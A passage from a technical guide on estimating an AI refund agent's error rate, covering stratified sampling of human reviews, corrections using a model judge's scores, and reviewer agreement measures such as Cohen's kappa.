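| Other grants | 75,000 | 250 | 5 | 2% | 300 | 1,500 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 166 | | | 4,460 |

The raw rate, 166 out of 1,000, is 16.6 percent. This is far too high as an estimate for the month, because flagged decisions make up 20 percent of the sample but only 2 percent of the population. The weighted estimate corrects for this:

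```
estimated error rate = sum of W × p over all strata

W = the stratum's share of all decisions
p = the share of its reviewed decisions that were wrong

0.02 × 0.60 + 0.19 × 0.08 + 0.04 × 0.06 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.0446
```

The agent therefore made about 4,460 errors in June, an error rate of 4.46 percent. Nearly three quarters of them were in decisions that no rule check had flagged. Only 1 in 50 of the other grants is wrong, so most of the errors among them would be hard to find one by one. But there are so many of these grants that they contain 1,500 errors, more than the flagged stratum.

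The same sample gives separate error rates for grants and refusals. Reviewers found errors in 60 of the 100 flagged grants they reviewed and 60 of the 100 flagged refusals, so each flagged group of 1,000 contains about 600 errors. Adding the estimates for the unflagged strata gives 2,340 wrongful grants, or 2.9 percent of the 80,000 grants, and 2,120 wrongful refusals, or 10.6 percent of the 20,000 refusals. The appeals alone were consistent with any wrongful refusal rate from 4.9 to 94.9 percent. If the reviewers' verdicts are right, the sample narrows that range to about 8 to 13 percent.

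### Calculating the margin of error

Another random draw would have produced a slightly different estimate. The standard error measures how much such estimates typically vary:

```
standard error = square root of the sum of W² × p × (1 − p) ÷ n

n = decisions reviewed in the stratum

standard error  = 0.0072
margin of error = 1.96 × 0.0072 = 0.0141
```

The estimate is therefore 4.46 percent, plus or minus 1.41 percentage points. If the retailer repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

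Choi and colleagues give a fuller formula that multiplies each stratum's term by 1 − n/N, where N is the number of decisions in the stratum. This factor corrects for the smaller unknown part that remains when reviewers check a large part of a stratum. We can ignore it here because it changes the margin by less than 0.01 points.

About 85 percent of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from the other grants. Reviewers found only five errors there, and one more would have added 300 to the estimated total. With so few errors, the symmetrical margin also sets the upper end too low. An exact binomial method, designed for small counts, gives a range of about 0.7 to 4.6 percent for this stratum, or roughly 500 to 3,450 errors.

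### Dividing the reviews among the strata

The retailer chose to review 200 flagged decisions because it wanted to learn about the flags as well as the total. If the total is all that matters, the best division is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It samples each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation, which measures how much the verdicts vary within it:

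```
reviews for a stratum = total reviews × (N × S) ÷ sum of N × S over all strata

S = square root of p × (1 − p)

other grants:  75,000 × 0.14 = 10,500
flagged:        2,000 × 0.49 =    980
all four strata together       17,584

other grants:  1,000 × 10,500 ÷ 17,584 = 597 reviews
flagged:       1,000 ×    980 ÷ 17,584 =  56 reviews
```

A large stratum needs more reviews because a mistake about its error rate applies to more decisions. A stratum where nearly every verdict is the same needs fewer, since the next verdict is easy to predict.

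This table compares ways to divide the 1,000 reviews. The four numbers in the second column are for flagged decisions, unflagged refusals, high-value grants and other grants, in that order. Margins are in percentage points.

| Design | Reviews | Margin on overall rate | Margin on flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer's design | 200, 400, 150, 250 | 1.41 | 6.8 |
| Equal numbers | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 1.46 | 6.1 |
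| Simple random sample | About 20, 190, 40, 750 | 1.28 | About 21 |
| Proportional to size | 20, 190, 40, 750 | 1.17 | 21 |
| Neyman | 56, 293, 54, 597 | 1.09 | 13 |
| Compromise | 100, 300, 100, 500 | 1.12 | 9.6 |

The retailer's 1,000 stratified reviews estimate the overall error rate only as precisely as a simple random sample of about 820 decisions would. But they estimate the error rate among flagged decisions to within 6.8 points, compared with about 21 points for a simple random sample. The compromise is probably the best choice for a retailer that cares about both rates, because it is almost as precise as Neyman allocation overall and still includes 100 flagged decisions.

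Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation. They divided a model's 8,000 answers to exam questions into strata by its stated confidence, then repeatedly drew samples of 200. With equal numbers from each stratum, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points. It fell to 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation. The usual formula gives a typical error of about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Most answers were in one large stratum, and equal allocation drew too much of each sample from the small ones.

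*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) explains that stratifying removes the variation between strata from the estimate's error, so it helps most when the strata have very different averages. The paper studies samples used to correct a model's scores, but the reasoning also applies to a plain error rate. A poor allocation can cancel this gain by taking too few cases from strata that vary a lot or make up much of the population. At the retailer, proportional allocation reduces the margin from 1.28 to 1.17, but moving reviews from other grants to flagged decisions then raises it to 1.41.

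The best design also depends on what the retailer wants to estimate. If it wanted to know how much money it wrongly paid, one mistaken refund of $2,000 would count as much as 100 mistaken refunds of $20. *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) estimated how much of $126.4 billion in grants to US colleges and universities was for research. Its sample included all the largest items and drew others with probability proportional to their dollar value. The retailer could likewise review every refund above some large amount, each with a sampling weight of 1, and sample the rest.

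Halving the margin of error takes four times as many reviews. With Neyman allocation, the retailer would need about 1,190 reviews for a margin of 1 point and about 4,750 for half a point. Using a model's scores can sometimes reduce these numbers.

### Planning without known error rates

The Neyman figures above use error rates that the retailer learned only by reviewing the sample. In June it would have had to guess them, perhaps from a small pilot. With a true error rate of 2 percent, a pilot of 20 of the other grants would have had a 67 percent chance of finding no errors. The estimated standard deviation would then have been zero, and Neyman allocation would have assigned no further reviews to that stratum, which contains three quarters of all decisions.

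*When and How to Pilot* (2026) describes this failure in experiments that compare two groups. If the pilot outcomes in one group are all the same, the rule assigns nobody else to it. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, found that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can do worse than splitting participants equally when outcomes vary by similar amounts in both groups or include rare extreme values. Rare errors cause a similar problem, because reviewers find nothing wrong in nearly every case and the estimate depends on a few reviews.

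Setting a minimum sample size for each stratum prevents the worst results. In Koomullil's simulations, Neyman allocation without a minimum also produced intervals that contained the true total less often than they should have. Giving every item a minimum chance of selection made the intervals contain the true total more often.

Reusing the pilot's verdicts in the final estimate can bias the estimated error rate downward. If the pilot happens to find too few errors in a stratum, that stratum receives few further reviews and its estimate stays too low. If the pilot finds too many, the stratum receives many more reviews, which correct the estimate. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that allocated reviews partly from pilot results and then reused the pilot's labels. For 19 question-answering systems, the method's 95 percent intervals contained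 the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time.

Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as a starting point, because it doesn't require a pilot or a guess about error rates. The retailer could use it in the first month, with a minimum of perhaps 100 reviews per stratum, and base each later month's allocation on earlier results. If the agent changes between months, the allocation will be less efficient, but the estimate will remain unbiased as long as the weights match each decision's actual chance of selection.

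### How much a small sample can establish

Inspectors at the US Department of Veterans Affairs have used both simple and stratified samples to check automated work. In December 2021 the department began using software to collect blood-pressure readings and prescriptions for veterans who had asked for a higher disability rating for hypertension. A 2023 report by the department's inspector general (VA OIG), *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project*, found that 16 of 60 decisions (27 percent) were wrong. The software only produced a summary sheet and employees decided the claims, so this is not the error rate of an automated decision-maker. The inspectors attributed the wrong decisions mainly to the project's guidance to employees, which differed from the department's manual.

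The inspectors drew two simple random samples, one of 30 claims from the 97 completed between December 2021 and May 2022, and one of 30 from the 86 completed between June and September 2022. Each sample contained eight errors, so weighting leaves the 27 percent unchanged. The margin of error is about 9 points, so roughly 32 to 66 of the 183 claims were wrong. This margin includes a correction for reviewing a large part of the population, because the inspectors read a third of the claims. The estimate is less precise for future claims handled by the same process, where the error rate could range from about 16 to 38 percent.

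Even the low end of that range justifies action, so 60 claims were enough to show that the department had a problem, but too few to show whether it was improving. Both samples contained eight errors, but the margin of error on the difference between the two periods is about 20 percentage points, so the process could have improved or worsened considerably.

The department's ordinary quality review had checked only three of the 183 claims and found no errors. If 27 percent of the claims were wrong, three claims chosen at random would all be correct about 39 percent of the time, so this result was almost no evidence that the decisions were accurate.

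The inspectors later used a stratified sample to study software that grants benefits to veterans' survivors without human involvement. The software follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model. For VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), they reviewed 80 of the 1,003 grants in which the cause of death was hypertension and 80 of the other 7,485. Each sampled hypertension case therefore represented about 13 grants, and each of the other sampled cases about 94.

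The same 160 cases produced a much more precise estimate for one type of error than for another. All 160 failed to follow the department's requirements for describing the evidence, so the inspectors could conclude that at least 7,969 of an estimated 8,119 eligible decisions had this defect. Only nine had errors that affected payments. The weighted estimate was 418 such decisions, with a 90 percent interval from 124 to 713. VA OIG therefore used the lower limit of a one-sided interval and reported only that at least 2 percent of decisions had payment errors.

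The department objected that the inspectors had not explained how they determined that hypertension claims were more prone to error. The inspectors replied that they had made no such finding. Early tests had suggested a higher risk, so they reviewed more of these claims to check. When an operator publishes its sampling plan, it should explain that it samples some groups more heavily to test a suspected risk, because readers can easily mistake heavier sampling for evidence that a group has more errors.

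### Limits for rare, severe errors

Some errors are so serious that the retailer needs to know about them even if they are very rare, such as sending a customer's refund to a stranger's account. Suppose that reviewers read 300 randomly chosen decisions and find none. If the true rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

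```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

n = 300:  p ≈ 1%
```

*Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A sample of 300 with no severe errors is therefore consistent with a rate of up to 1 percent, or 1,000 severe errors among June's 100,000 decisions. The retailer would need 3,000 reviews with no severe errors to lower that limit to 100, and 30,000 to lower it to 10.

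*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a paper on harms from medical treatments, advises researchers who find no events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. At the retailer, a reviewer who sees only the agent's file might not notice that the account belonged to a stranger. The 1 percent limit would then apply only to severe errors visible in the file.

The rule can't be applied directly to the total of a stratified sample. If the 1,000 reviews in the retailer's design had found no severe errors, applying the rule to the total would give a limit of 3 in 1,000, or 300 errors in the month. That limit is too low because all the severe errors might be among the other grants, where reviewers read only 250 files. The limit for that stratum is 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2 percent, which allows about 900 errors.

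Random review is therefore an inefficient way to look for very rare errors. A better way is to write a rule check for each known kind of severe error, run it on all 100,000 decisions and have people review every decision it flags. For example, a program could compare the account that received each refund with the one that paid for the order. These checks find only the kinds of error that someone has thought of, so the retailer still needs the random sample to find others.

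### Repeated decisions about one customer

If a customer asks five times about the same lost parcel and the agent wrongly refuses each time, the agent has made five wrong decisions affecting one customer, who has five chances of entering a sample of decisions. The Department of Labor warns of this effect in its samples of benefit payments, where people who receive benefits for longer are more likely to appear. Analysts who want to describe claimants rather than payments have to adjust the weights.

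A retailer that wants to know what share of its customers were wronged should draw customers at random and review all of each one's decisions. But it can't treat those decisions as independent, because an agent that misunderstands a customer once will probably do so again. The usual correction is:

```
effective number of reviews = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

m = decisions reviewed per customer
r = correlation between verdicts on the same customer's decisions

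n = 1,000, m = 4, r = 0.5:  1,000 ÷ 2.5 = 400
```

In this example, 1,000 reviews of 250 customers are only as informative about the error rate as 400 independent reviews. Ignoring this would make the reported margin of error about a third smaller than it should be.

Drawing single decisions at random avoids this problem when the aim is to estimate June's error rate, because the draw ignores who the customer is. But the margin of error then covers only June's decisions. If one group of fraudsters made 500 of June's claims and then stopped, July's error rate could differ from June's by more than the margin.

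Decisions about different customers can also depend on the same judgement. In Koomullil's data, 45,082 grant records worth $13.9 billion listed only "Education" as their purpose, so one decision about how to classify that word determined the label for all of them. A refund agent might misread a clause in the same way for thousands of customers. When reviewers find such an error, the retailer should search all its records for decisions that relied on the same reading, rather than wait for reviewers to find them one at a time in the sample.

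### Changes in the mix of cases

The overall error rate can change even if the agent's accuracy on each kind of case stays the same. Suppose a later month has 29,000 unflagged refusals instead of 19,000, and 65,000 other grants instead of 75,000. If the error rate in each stratum is unchanged, the estimated number of errors rises from 4,460 to 5,060, and the overall rate from 4.46 to 5.06 percent.

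The retailer needs the new month's stratum sizes to estimate how many errors occurred. To find out whether the agent became less accurate, the retailer can also apply June's sizes to the new error rates. Here that would give 4.46 percent again, so the change in the mix of strata accounts for the whole increase.

This comparison can hide a problem, because the agent decides whether to grant or refuse. If a new version wrongly refuses thousands of customers whom the old one would have paid, the growth in refusals is part of the fault, and holding the share of refusals constant removes that growth from the comparison. The retailer should therefore compare months using groups that the agent can't affect, such as claim type and order value. It can calculate each group's error rate from the same reviewed decisions and their sampling weights, then combine the rates using June's mix of claims.

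## Using a model's scores to get more from each human review

A model judge can read all 100,000 of the refund agent's June decisions, while the retailer can pay people to read only 1,000. The retailer still needs human reviewers because the judge may approve every forbidden write it sees. But it can make their sample more informative by using the judge's verdicts to choose which decisions they read and, after the review, to adjust the estimated error rate.

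### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose the judge fails 6.3 percent of June's decisions. This is not the error rate, because the judge fails some correct decisions and passes some wrong ones. To measure how far off it is, the retailer draws a simple random sample, has people review it without seeing the judge's verdicts, and compares the two verdicts on each decision. The average difference in the sample is an estimate of the judge's bias, which the retailer can then remove:

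```
corrected estimate = F + average of (Y − f) over the sample

Y = 1 if the reviewer finds the decision wrong, otherwise 0
f = 1 if the judge fails the decision, otherwise 0
F = the judge's failure rate over all decisions
```

Angelopoulos and colleagues named this approach prediction-powered inference in 2023, though survey statisticians already used similar corrections. The estimate is unbiased however biased the judge is, because over many random draws the average of Y − f equals the true error rate minus F, and adding F leaves the true error rate. For example, if reviewers find that 4.5 percent of the sample is wrong and the judge marks every decision wrong, the estimate is 100 + (4.5 − 100) = 4.5 percent, the same as without a judge.

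"True" here means the rate that the reviewers would find if they read everything. The correction removes the judge's mistakes but not theirs.

In the retailer's sample of 1,000, the verdicts are:

| | Judge fails | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer finds an error | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| Reviewer finds no error | 25 | 930 | 955 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The judge marked 6.0 percent of the sample as failures and the reviewers marked 4.5 percent, so the corrected estimate is 6.3 + (4.5 − 6.0) = 4.8 percent.

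The judge's average covers every decision, so it has no sampling error. The estimate's only sampling error comes from the differences between the judge's and the reviewers' verdicts, which are zero for 965 of the 1,000 decisions. The differences have a variance of 0.0348, compared with 0.0430 for the reviewers' verdicts alone, so the correction cuts the variance of the estimate by about 19 percent.

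The sample has to be random. If people had read only decisions that the judge failed, they would have found errors in 58.3 percent of them, an average difference of −41.7 points from the judge's verdicts. Applying that difference to all decisions would give a corrected error rate of −35 percent, which is impossible.

### Tuning the correction

The plain correction treats each extra decision that the judge fails as one extra error. But in the sample, only 58.3 percent of the decisions that the judge failed were wrong, as were 1.1 percent of those it passed. An extra failure from the judge is therefore worth about 0.57 of an error. A tuned version of the method, known as PPI++, uses this number as a coefficient:

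```
tuned estimate = average of Y in the sample + c × (F − average of f in the sample)

c = covariance of Y and f ÷ variance of f = 0.0323 ÷ 0.0564 = 0.57

4.5% + 0.57 × (6.3% − 6.0%) = 4.67%
```

A coefficient of 0 leaves out the judge's scores, and a coefficient of 1 gives the plain correction. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for any coefficient fixed in advance, because the term in brackets averages zero over many random samples. The coefficient can be negative, so even a judge that tends to disagree with people can help. Calculating the coefficient from the same sample can introduce a small bias, which the retailer could avoid by using last month's coefficient.

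With the best coefficient, the variance falls by the squared correlation between the two sets of verdicts, here 0.43:

| Method | Estimated error rate | Margin of error (points) | Unaided reviews needed for that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 4.50% | 1.28 | 1,000 |
| Plain correction | 4.80% | 1.16 | About 1,240 |
| Tuned correction | 4.67% | 0.97 | About 1,750 |

Gao and colleagues tested the method on human ratings of machine translations. They repeatedly hid most of the ratings and estimated the difference in quality between two systems. Intervals based only on one model judge's scores were very narrow but contained the true difference about 30 percent of the time, instead of the intended 95. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone. But in separate simulations with few human labels,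 the standard significance test for the corrected estimate gave too many false positives, so a retailer with only a few dozen human reviews cannot rely on the usual margin of error.

### How many human reviews are enough

The squared correlation also determines how many reviews the retailer can save. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a rule of thumb: when the judge has scored far more cases than people have, the number of human labels needed falls by about the squared correlation. A squared correlation of 0.5 halves the work. For yes-or-no verdicts, their formulas give this correlation from three numbers that a retailer can estimate in a pilot:

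```
squared correlation = J² × p × (1 − p) ÷ (F × (1 − F))

p = error rate                                     = 0.045
J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.778 + 0.974 − 1 = 0.752
F = judge's failure rate in the sample             = 0.060

0.752² × 0.0430 ÷ 0.0564 = 0.43
```

A margin of one percentage point would take about 1,650 reviews in a simple random sample without the judge, and about 940 with it.

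Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, also accounts for the number of cases the judge scores:

```
n = N ÷ (1 + (N ÷ n* − 1) ÷ (1 − R²))

n  = human reviews needed with the judge
n* = human reviews needed without it
N  = cases the judge scores
R² = squared correlation
```

In Kim's example, a study needs 200 human reviews without a judge (n\*), and R² is 0.7. If the judge scores 2,000 cases, 65 human reviews are enough. Scoring more cases brings diminishing returns, because the number of human reviews can't fall below n\* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. A weak judge saves few reviews however many cases it scores. If R² is 0.1 and a study needs 100 human reviews without a judge, doubling the judge's cases from 200 to 400 only reduces the human reviews from 95 to 92. The retailer's judge already scores every decision, so only a better judge would reduce the human reviews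 further.

### Choosing which decisions people read

The retailer could instead use the judge's verdicts to define strata. The judge failed 6,300 of June's decisions and passed 93,700. If the retailer reviews a proportional share of each, 63 failed and 937 passed, and weights the results as usual, the margin is about 0.98 points, almost the same as with the tuned correction. Applying the correction within these strata would not reduce the margin further, because every decision in a stratum has the same verdict from the judge.

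Stratifying and correcting therefore use much of the same information, so their savings can't simply be added together. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu and colleagues measured this overlap for judges that give a score rather than a yes or no. They used three collections of human preferences between chatbots' answers, plus 19 question-answering systems, and revealed human labels for a quarter of the items. Their reference method sorted items into ten strata by score, sampled each stratum in proportion to its size and averaged the human labels with no correction. On the preference data, leaving out the score strata raised the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) by 7 to 62 percent.

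With the ten score strata in place, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1.00 to 5.27 percent, even with coefficients calculated from all the human labels, which no operator would have. Without score strata, a correction fitted to the sampled labels reduced the error on the preference data by 5 to 38 percent. A retailer that has already drawn a simple random sample can therefore gain a lot from correcting it, but correction adds little after fine stratification by score.

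Using too many strata can also make the estimate worse. In one of the preference collections, spreading 100 labels over 40 strata left 30 of the strata with only two labels each, and halving the number of strata gave a better estimate.

Sampling some strata more heavily can reduce the margin further. Neyman allocation would give about 244 reviews to the decisions that the retailer's judge failed and 756 to those it passed, which reduces the margin to 0.79 points. But with 900 reviews of failed decisions and 100 of passed ones, the margin would be 1.9 points, worse than if the retailer ignored the judge. The passed decisions contain about 1,000 of the month's errors, and 100 reviews are too few to estimate that number well.

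Liu and colleagues found the same risk when they allocated labels according to the judge's stated uncertainty. Compared with proportional sampling, the error fell for 13 of the 19 systems, but the changes ranged from a 49.5 percent decrease to a 71.7 percent increase. In the worst case, the judge was overconfident. It assigned near-certain probabilities that the cited evidence supported the answers in its top stratum, so the rule cut that stratum's labels from 25 to 5, but people found that 23 percent of those answers lacked support. Making the judges' probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, while making them less extreme reduced it in 20. If the retailer allocates reviews by confidence, it should therefore move only part of the way from proportional sampling and keep a minimum number of reviews in every stratum.

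More elaborate methods need to be compared with simple stratified sampling as well as uniform sampling. Liu and colleagues tested one that uses a pilot to choose individual items for labelling. It beat its own version with uniform sampling on 18 of the 19 systems, but beat proportional sampling from score strata on only four. If a vendor reports only savings over uniform sampling, a simple stratified sample may work better than its product.

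### Stratifying by the judge's reliability

A judge may be reliable on lost parcels but poor at assessing damaged goods. Kim calculates how many fewer human reviews an operator needs if more of them go to the kind of case the judge predicts badly. In one example, the judge scores 500 cases of each of two kinds, with squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.3, and the target is the precision that 200 human reviews would give without the judge. The best design needs 94 human reviews, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. Sampling both kinds at the same rate would require about 101.

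The saving depends on how much the judge's reliability varies. It was 12.9 percent when the squared correlations were 0.8 and 0.1, but barely 2 percent when they were 0.6 and 0.3. The retailer should therefore stratify by claim type if it already records the type, but it has little reason to build a complicated system to do so.

If the retailer also plans to correct the estimate, it should choose different strata from those that suit a plain average. Mozer and colleagues show that it helps most to group cases on which the judge errs in the same direction. For example, damage claims that the judge assesses too strictly would form one group and lost parcels that it assesses too leniently another, even if the agent's error rate is the same in both. Each group's share of the reviews should then depend on its size and on how much the human-minus-judge difference varies within it.

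Concentrating human reviews where the model judge is least accurate can make the overall estimate worse. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, estimated how polite or offensive people of different ages found various texts. Their method predicts where a model's ratings will be furthest from people's, collects more human ratings there and reweights the results. For politeness, it collected an average of 12.2 ratings from people aged 50 and over instead of 9.2, and the error for that group fell from 13.63 to 11.23 percentage points. But the average error across all age groups rose from 6.35 to 7.10 points. For offensiveness, the oldest group's error fell from 5.64 to 5.24 points while the average rose from 3.86 to 6.04. This trade-off makes sense if the retailer mainly wants to know how the agent treats one poorly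 understood group of customers.

An operator that wants to measure the judge's reliability rather than the agent's error rate can choose cases differently. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random subsets and has people label the one in which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them over the full set. Across 15 datasets, this reduced the error in the estimated human–judge correlation by an average of 18.7 percent compared with a single random subset, and the number of human labels needed by 32.5 percent. However, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. The retailer could use the method to compare candidate judges, but should keep a random sample with known selection probabilities to estimate the agent's error rate.

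### Working from the judge's error rates

An older correction, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 for medical tests, uses the human sample only to learn how often the judge errs:

```
error rate = (F − a) ÷ (s − a)

F = judge's failure rate over all decisions         = 6.3%
a = share of correct decisions the judge fails      = 25 ÷ 955 = 2.6%
s = share of wrong decisions the judge fails        = 35 ÷ 45  = 77.8%

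(6.3 − 2.6) ÷ (77.8 − 2.6) = 4.9%
```

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples this estimate is less precise than even the plain correction. For the retailer, its margin is 1.48 points, wider than the 1.28 points from ignoring the judge. The estimate does not directly use the 4.5 percent error rate that reviewers found in a random sample.

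This method lets an operator measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for the next version of the agent. Reusing them is risky, because a judge may assess one version's work better than another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models' answers to exam questions and measured J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The retailer therefore needs a new sample of human reviews for each major version of the agent, at least until it has evidence that the judge's error rates stay the same.

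Modelling the judge's errors can still help when human labels are scarce. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the judge's rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with methods that did not use strata. Estimating separate rates for strata based on the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30 percent compared with the best alternative.

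This method introduces some bias, which more data will not reduce if the assumed range is wrong. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, the most damaging mistake is being wrong about how often the judge marks correct work as a failure. With 1,000 reviews, the retailer has enough data to use the unbiased method.

### When the gain disappears

**Rare errors.** The same judge becomes less useful as the agent improves. With its sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the formula for the squared correlation gives:

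| Agent's error rate | Share of human reviews saved |
|---|---|
| 10% | 56% |
| 4.5% | 43% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the judge marks about 27 of every 1,000 decisions as wrong, but fewer than one of those is actually wrong, so its verdict is little help in locating errors. The plain correction would make the estimate less precise here. Even at an error rate of 1 percent, it would nearly triple the variance.

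**Shared blind spots.** If the judge runs on a similar model to the agent, it may misread the same clause in the same way. If it had caught only 10 of the sample's 45 errors, with the same 25 false alarms, the tuned correction would save 5 percent of the reviews instead of 43. The estimate would remain unbiased because people would still find the other 35 errors, but the retailer would get almost no benefit from the 100,000 verdicts it paid for.

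Blind spots are also hard to notice in an overall average. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a fall in quality confined to one topic, on a measure that a cheap judge could not assess. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild fall, even when a stronger judge rechecked 30 percent of the cases, but one that tested each topic separately did with the same amount of rechecking.

The correction compares the judge's verdicts on the sample with its verdicts on all decisions, so both sets must come from the same version of the judge with the same instructions. Suppose the retailer scores the sample with one version, which fails 6.0 percent, and then scores the whole month with a stricter version, which fails 8.0 percent. The tuned estimate would be 4.5 + 0.57 × 2.0 = 5.6 percent, and nearly all of the increase above 4.5 percent would come from the new version. The retailer should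 record the version and instructions with every verdict, and score the sample again if either changes.

A new version of the judge also makes trends misleading, since a rise in the share of decisions it fails could mean a worse agent or a stricter judge. Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of cases with human labels. Changes in the agent can't affect these cases, so if the judge's verdicts change, the judge has changed. When Li replaced one version of a Gemini model with another, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. The usual practice of repeating a significance test after every new result raised false alarms in 75 percent of runs in which nothing had changed.

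If reviewers can see what the judge decided, some will defer to it. Suppose they accept 20 of its 25 false alarms and overlook 5 of the 10 errors it missed. The judge and the reviewers would agree on 55 errors, and each would find 5 that the other didn't. The tuned estimate would rise from 4.67 to about 6.3 percent, the same as the judge's uncorrected figure, while the apparent saving would rise from 43 to 83 percent. If agreement suddenly improves, the retailer should check what its reviewers can see on the screen.

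## Making reviewers' verdicts reliable

The estimate of 4,460 errors in June treats every reviewer's verdict as right, but even trained reviewers can be unreliable. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that investigates whether attackers have taken over a company's advertising account. Trained outside reviewers judged 397 hard cases, and their verdicts were compared with reference verdicts from Meta's experts. The reviewers agreed with the experts 84 percent of the time, but only about 15 percent of the accounts were compromised, so a reviewer who called every account safe would have agreed about as often. The reviewers found only 52 percent of the compromised accounts, and only 51 percent of the accounts they called compromised were.

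### The case file and its questions

A reviewer should start from the facts in the decision record, not from a live system. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at a logistics company that audits disputes over damaged parcels. One company system displays the current liability code, which an auditor may have changed minutes earlier. When the team's written rules relied on that code, the rules' accuracy fell from 90 to 70 percent until the team found the cause.

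The program that assembles the files can also lose facts. Before labelling began, Im found that the program had cut some tool results short, and rebuilt every file. The retailer should compare a few finished files with the original records before anyone reviews them.

The file can open in three stages, with one question at each:

| Stage | What the reviewer sees | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The claim, the facts recorded at the time and the policy then in force | Does the policy call for a grant or a refusal? |
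| Process | The agent's tool calls and its decision | Did the agent check the facts that the policy requires? |
| Outcome | Facts that arrived later | Do these facts change the answer about the policy? |

The reviewer has to save each answer before the next stage opens. A program compares the policy answer with the agent's decision, so nobody has to approve or reject what the agent did. For the refund that a signed delivery slip later showed to be fraudulent, the reviewer would first answer "grant", then confirm that the agent opened the tracking record, and finally change the answer to "refuse". The retailer would count this as a wrongful grant but see that the agent could not have avoided it.

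Each question also needs a "cannot tell" option, with a space to name the missing fact. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had law students audit 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided against defendants, most of whom never responded to the lawsuit. The researchers split each legal requirement into small questions, and the students marked only 11 of 8,400 answers "unclear". The audit did not count unclear answers as errors, so its error rates are minimums.

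### Second reviews and adjudication

A second person should review a random subset of each stratum without seeing the first person's answers. Im's study shows how to handle disagreements. The two annotators practised on an episode from outside the sample and fixed the written guideline, then labelled the 120 episodes separately. Afterwards, they met once to clarify the question on policy compliance, where they had agreed least, and answered it once more. Im had planned this step in advance and did not keep repeating it to improve the agreement.

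The annotators still disagreed about something in 62 of the 120 episodes. They settled these disagreements in a second meeting, wrote down a reason for each final label and kept the original labels. Im then repeated the comparison of evaluators using only the labels the two had independently agreed on. The main conclusions held, although the ranking of the evaluators on policy compliance changed.

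When reviewers settle a disagreement in a meeting, the more senior or more stubborn person may win. Worledge and colleagues avoided this by collecting three independent answers and taking the majority. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 percent of errors and wrongly fails 2 percent of correct decisions. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of three misses 2.8 percent of errors and wrongly fails 0.12 percent of correct decisions. The real gain will be smaller because reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases.

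### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of decisions on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It can be high by chance when nearly every decision is correct. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

```
kappa = (A − C) ÷ (1 − C)

A = raw agreement
C = agreement expected by chance
  = (share the first fails × share the second fails)
    + (share the first passes × share the second passes)
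```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two people review 100 flagged decisions and 100 of the ordinary, unflagged grants:

| | Flagged decisions | Other grants |
|---|---|---|
| Both find an error | 59 | 1 |
| Only the first finds an error | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second finds an error | 1 | 1 |
| Neither finds an error | 39 | 97 |
| Raw agreement | 98% | 98% |
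| Agreement expected by chance | 52% | 96.1% |
| Kappa | 0.96 | 0.49 |

Among the other grants, each reviewer found two errors, but they agreed on only one. This disagreement barely affects raw agreement, which comes mostly from the 97 easy passes. Worledge and colleagues had a similar result on one legal requirement, with 92 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.50. The students passed every case on two other requirements, so agreement was 100 percent and kappa could not be calculated.

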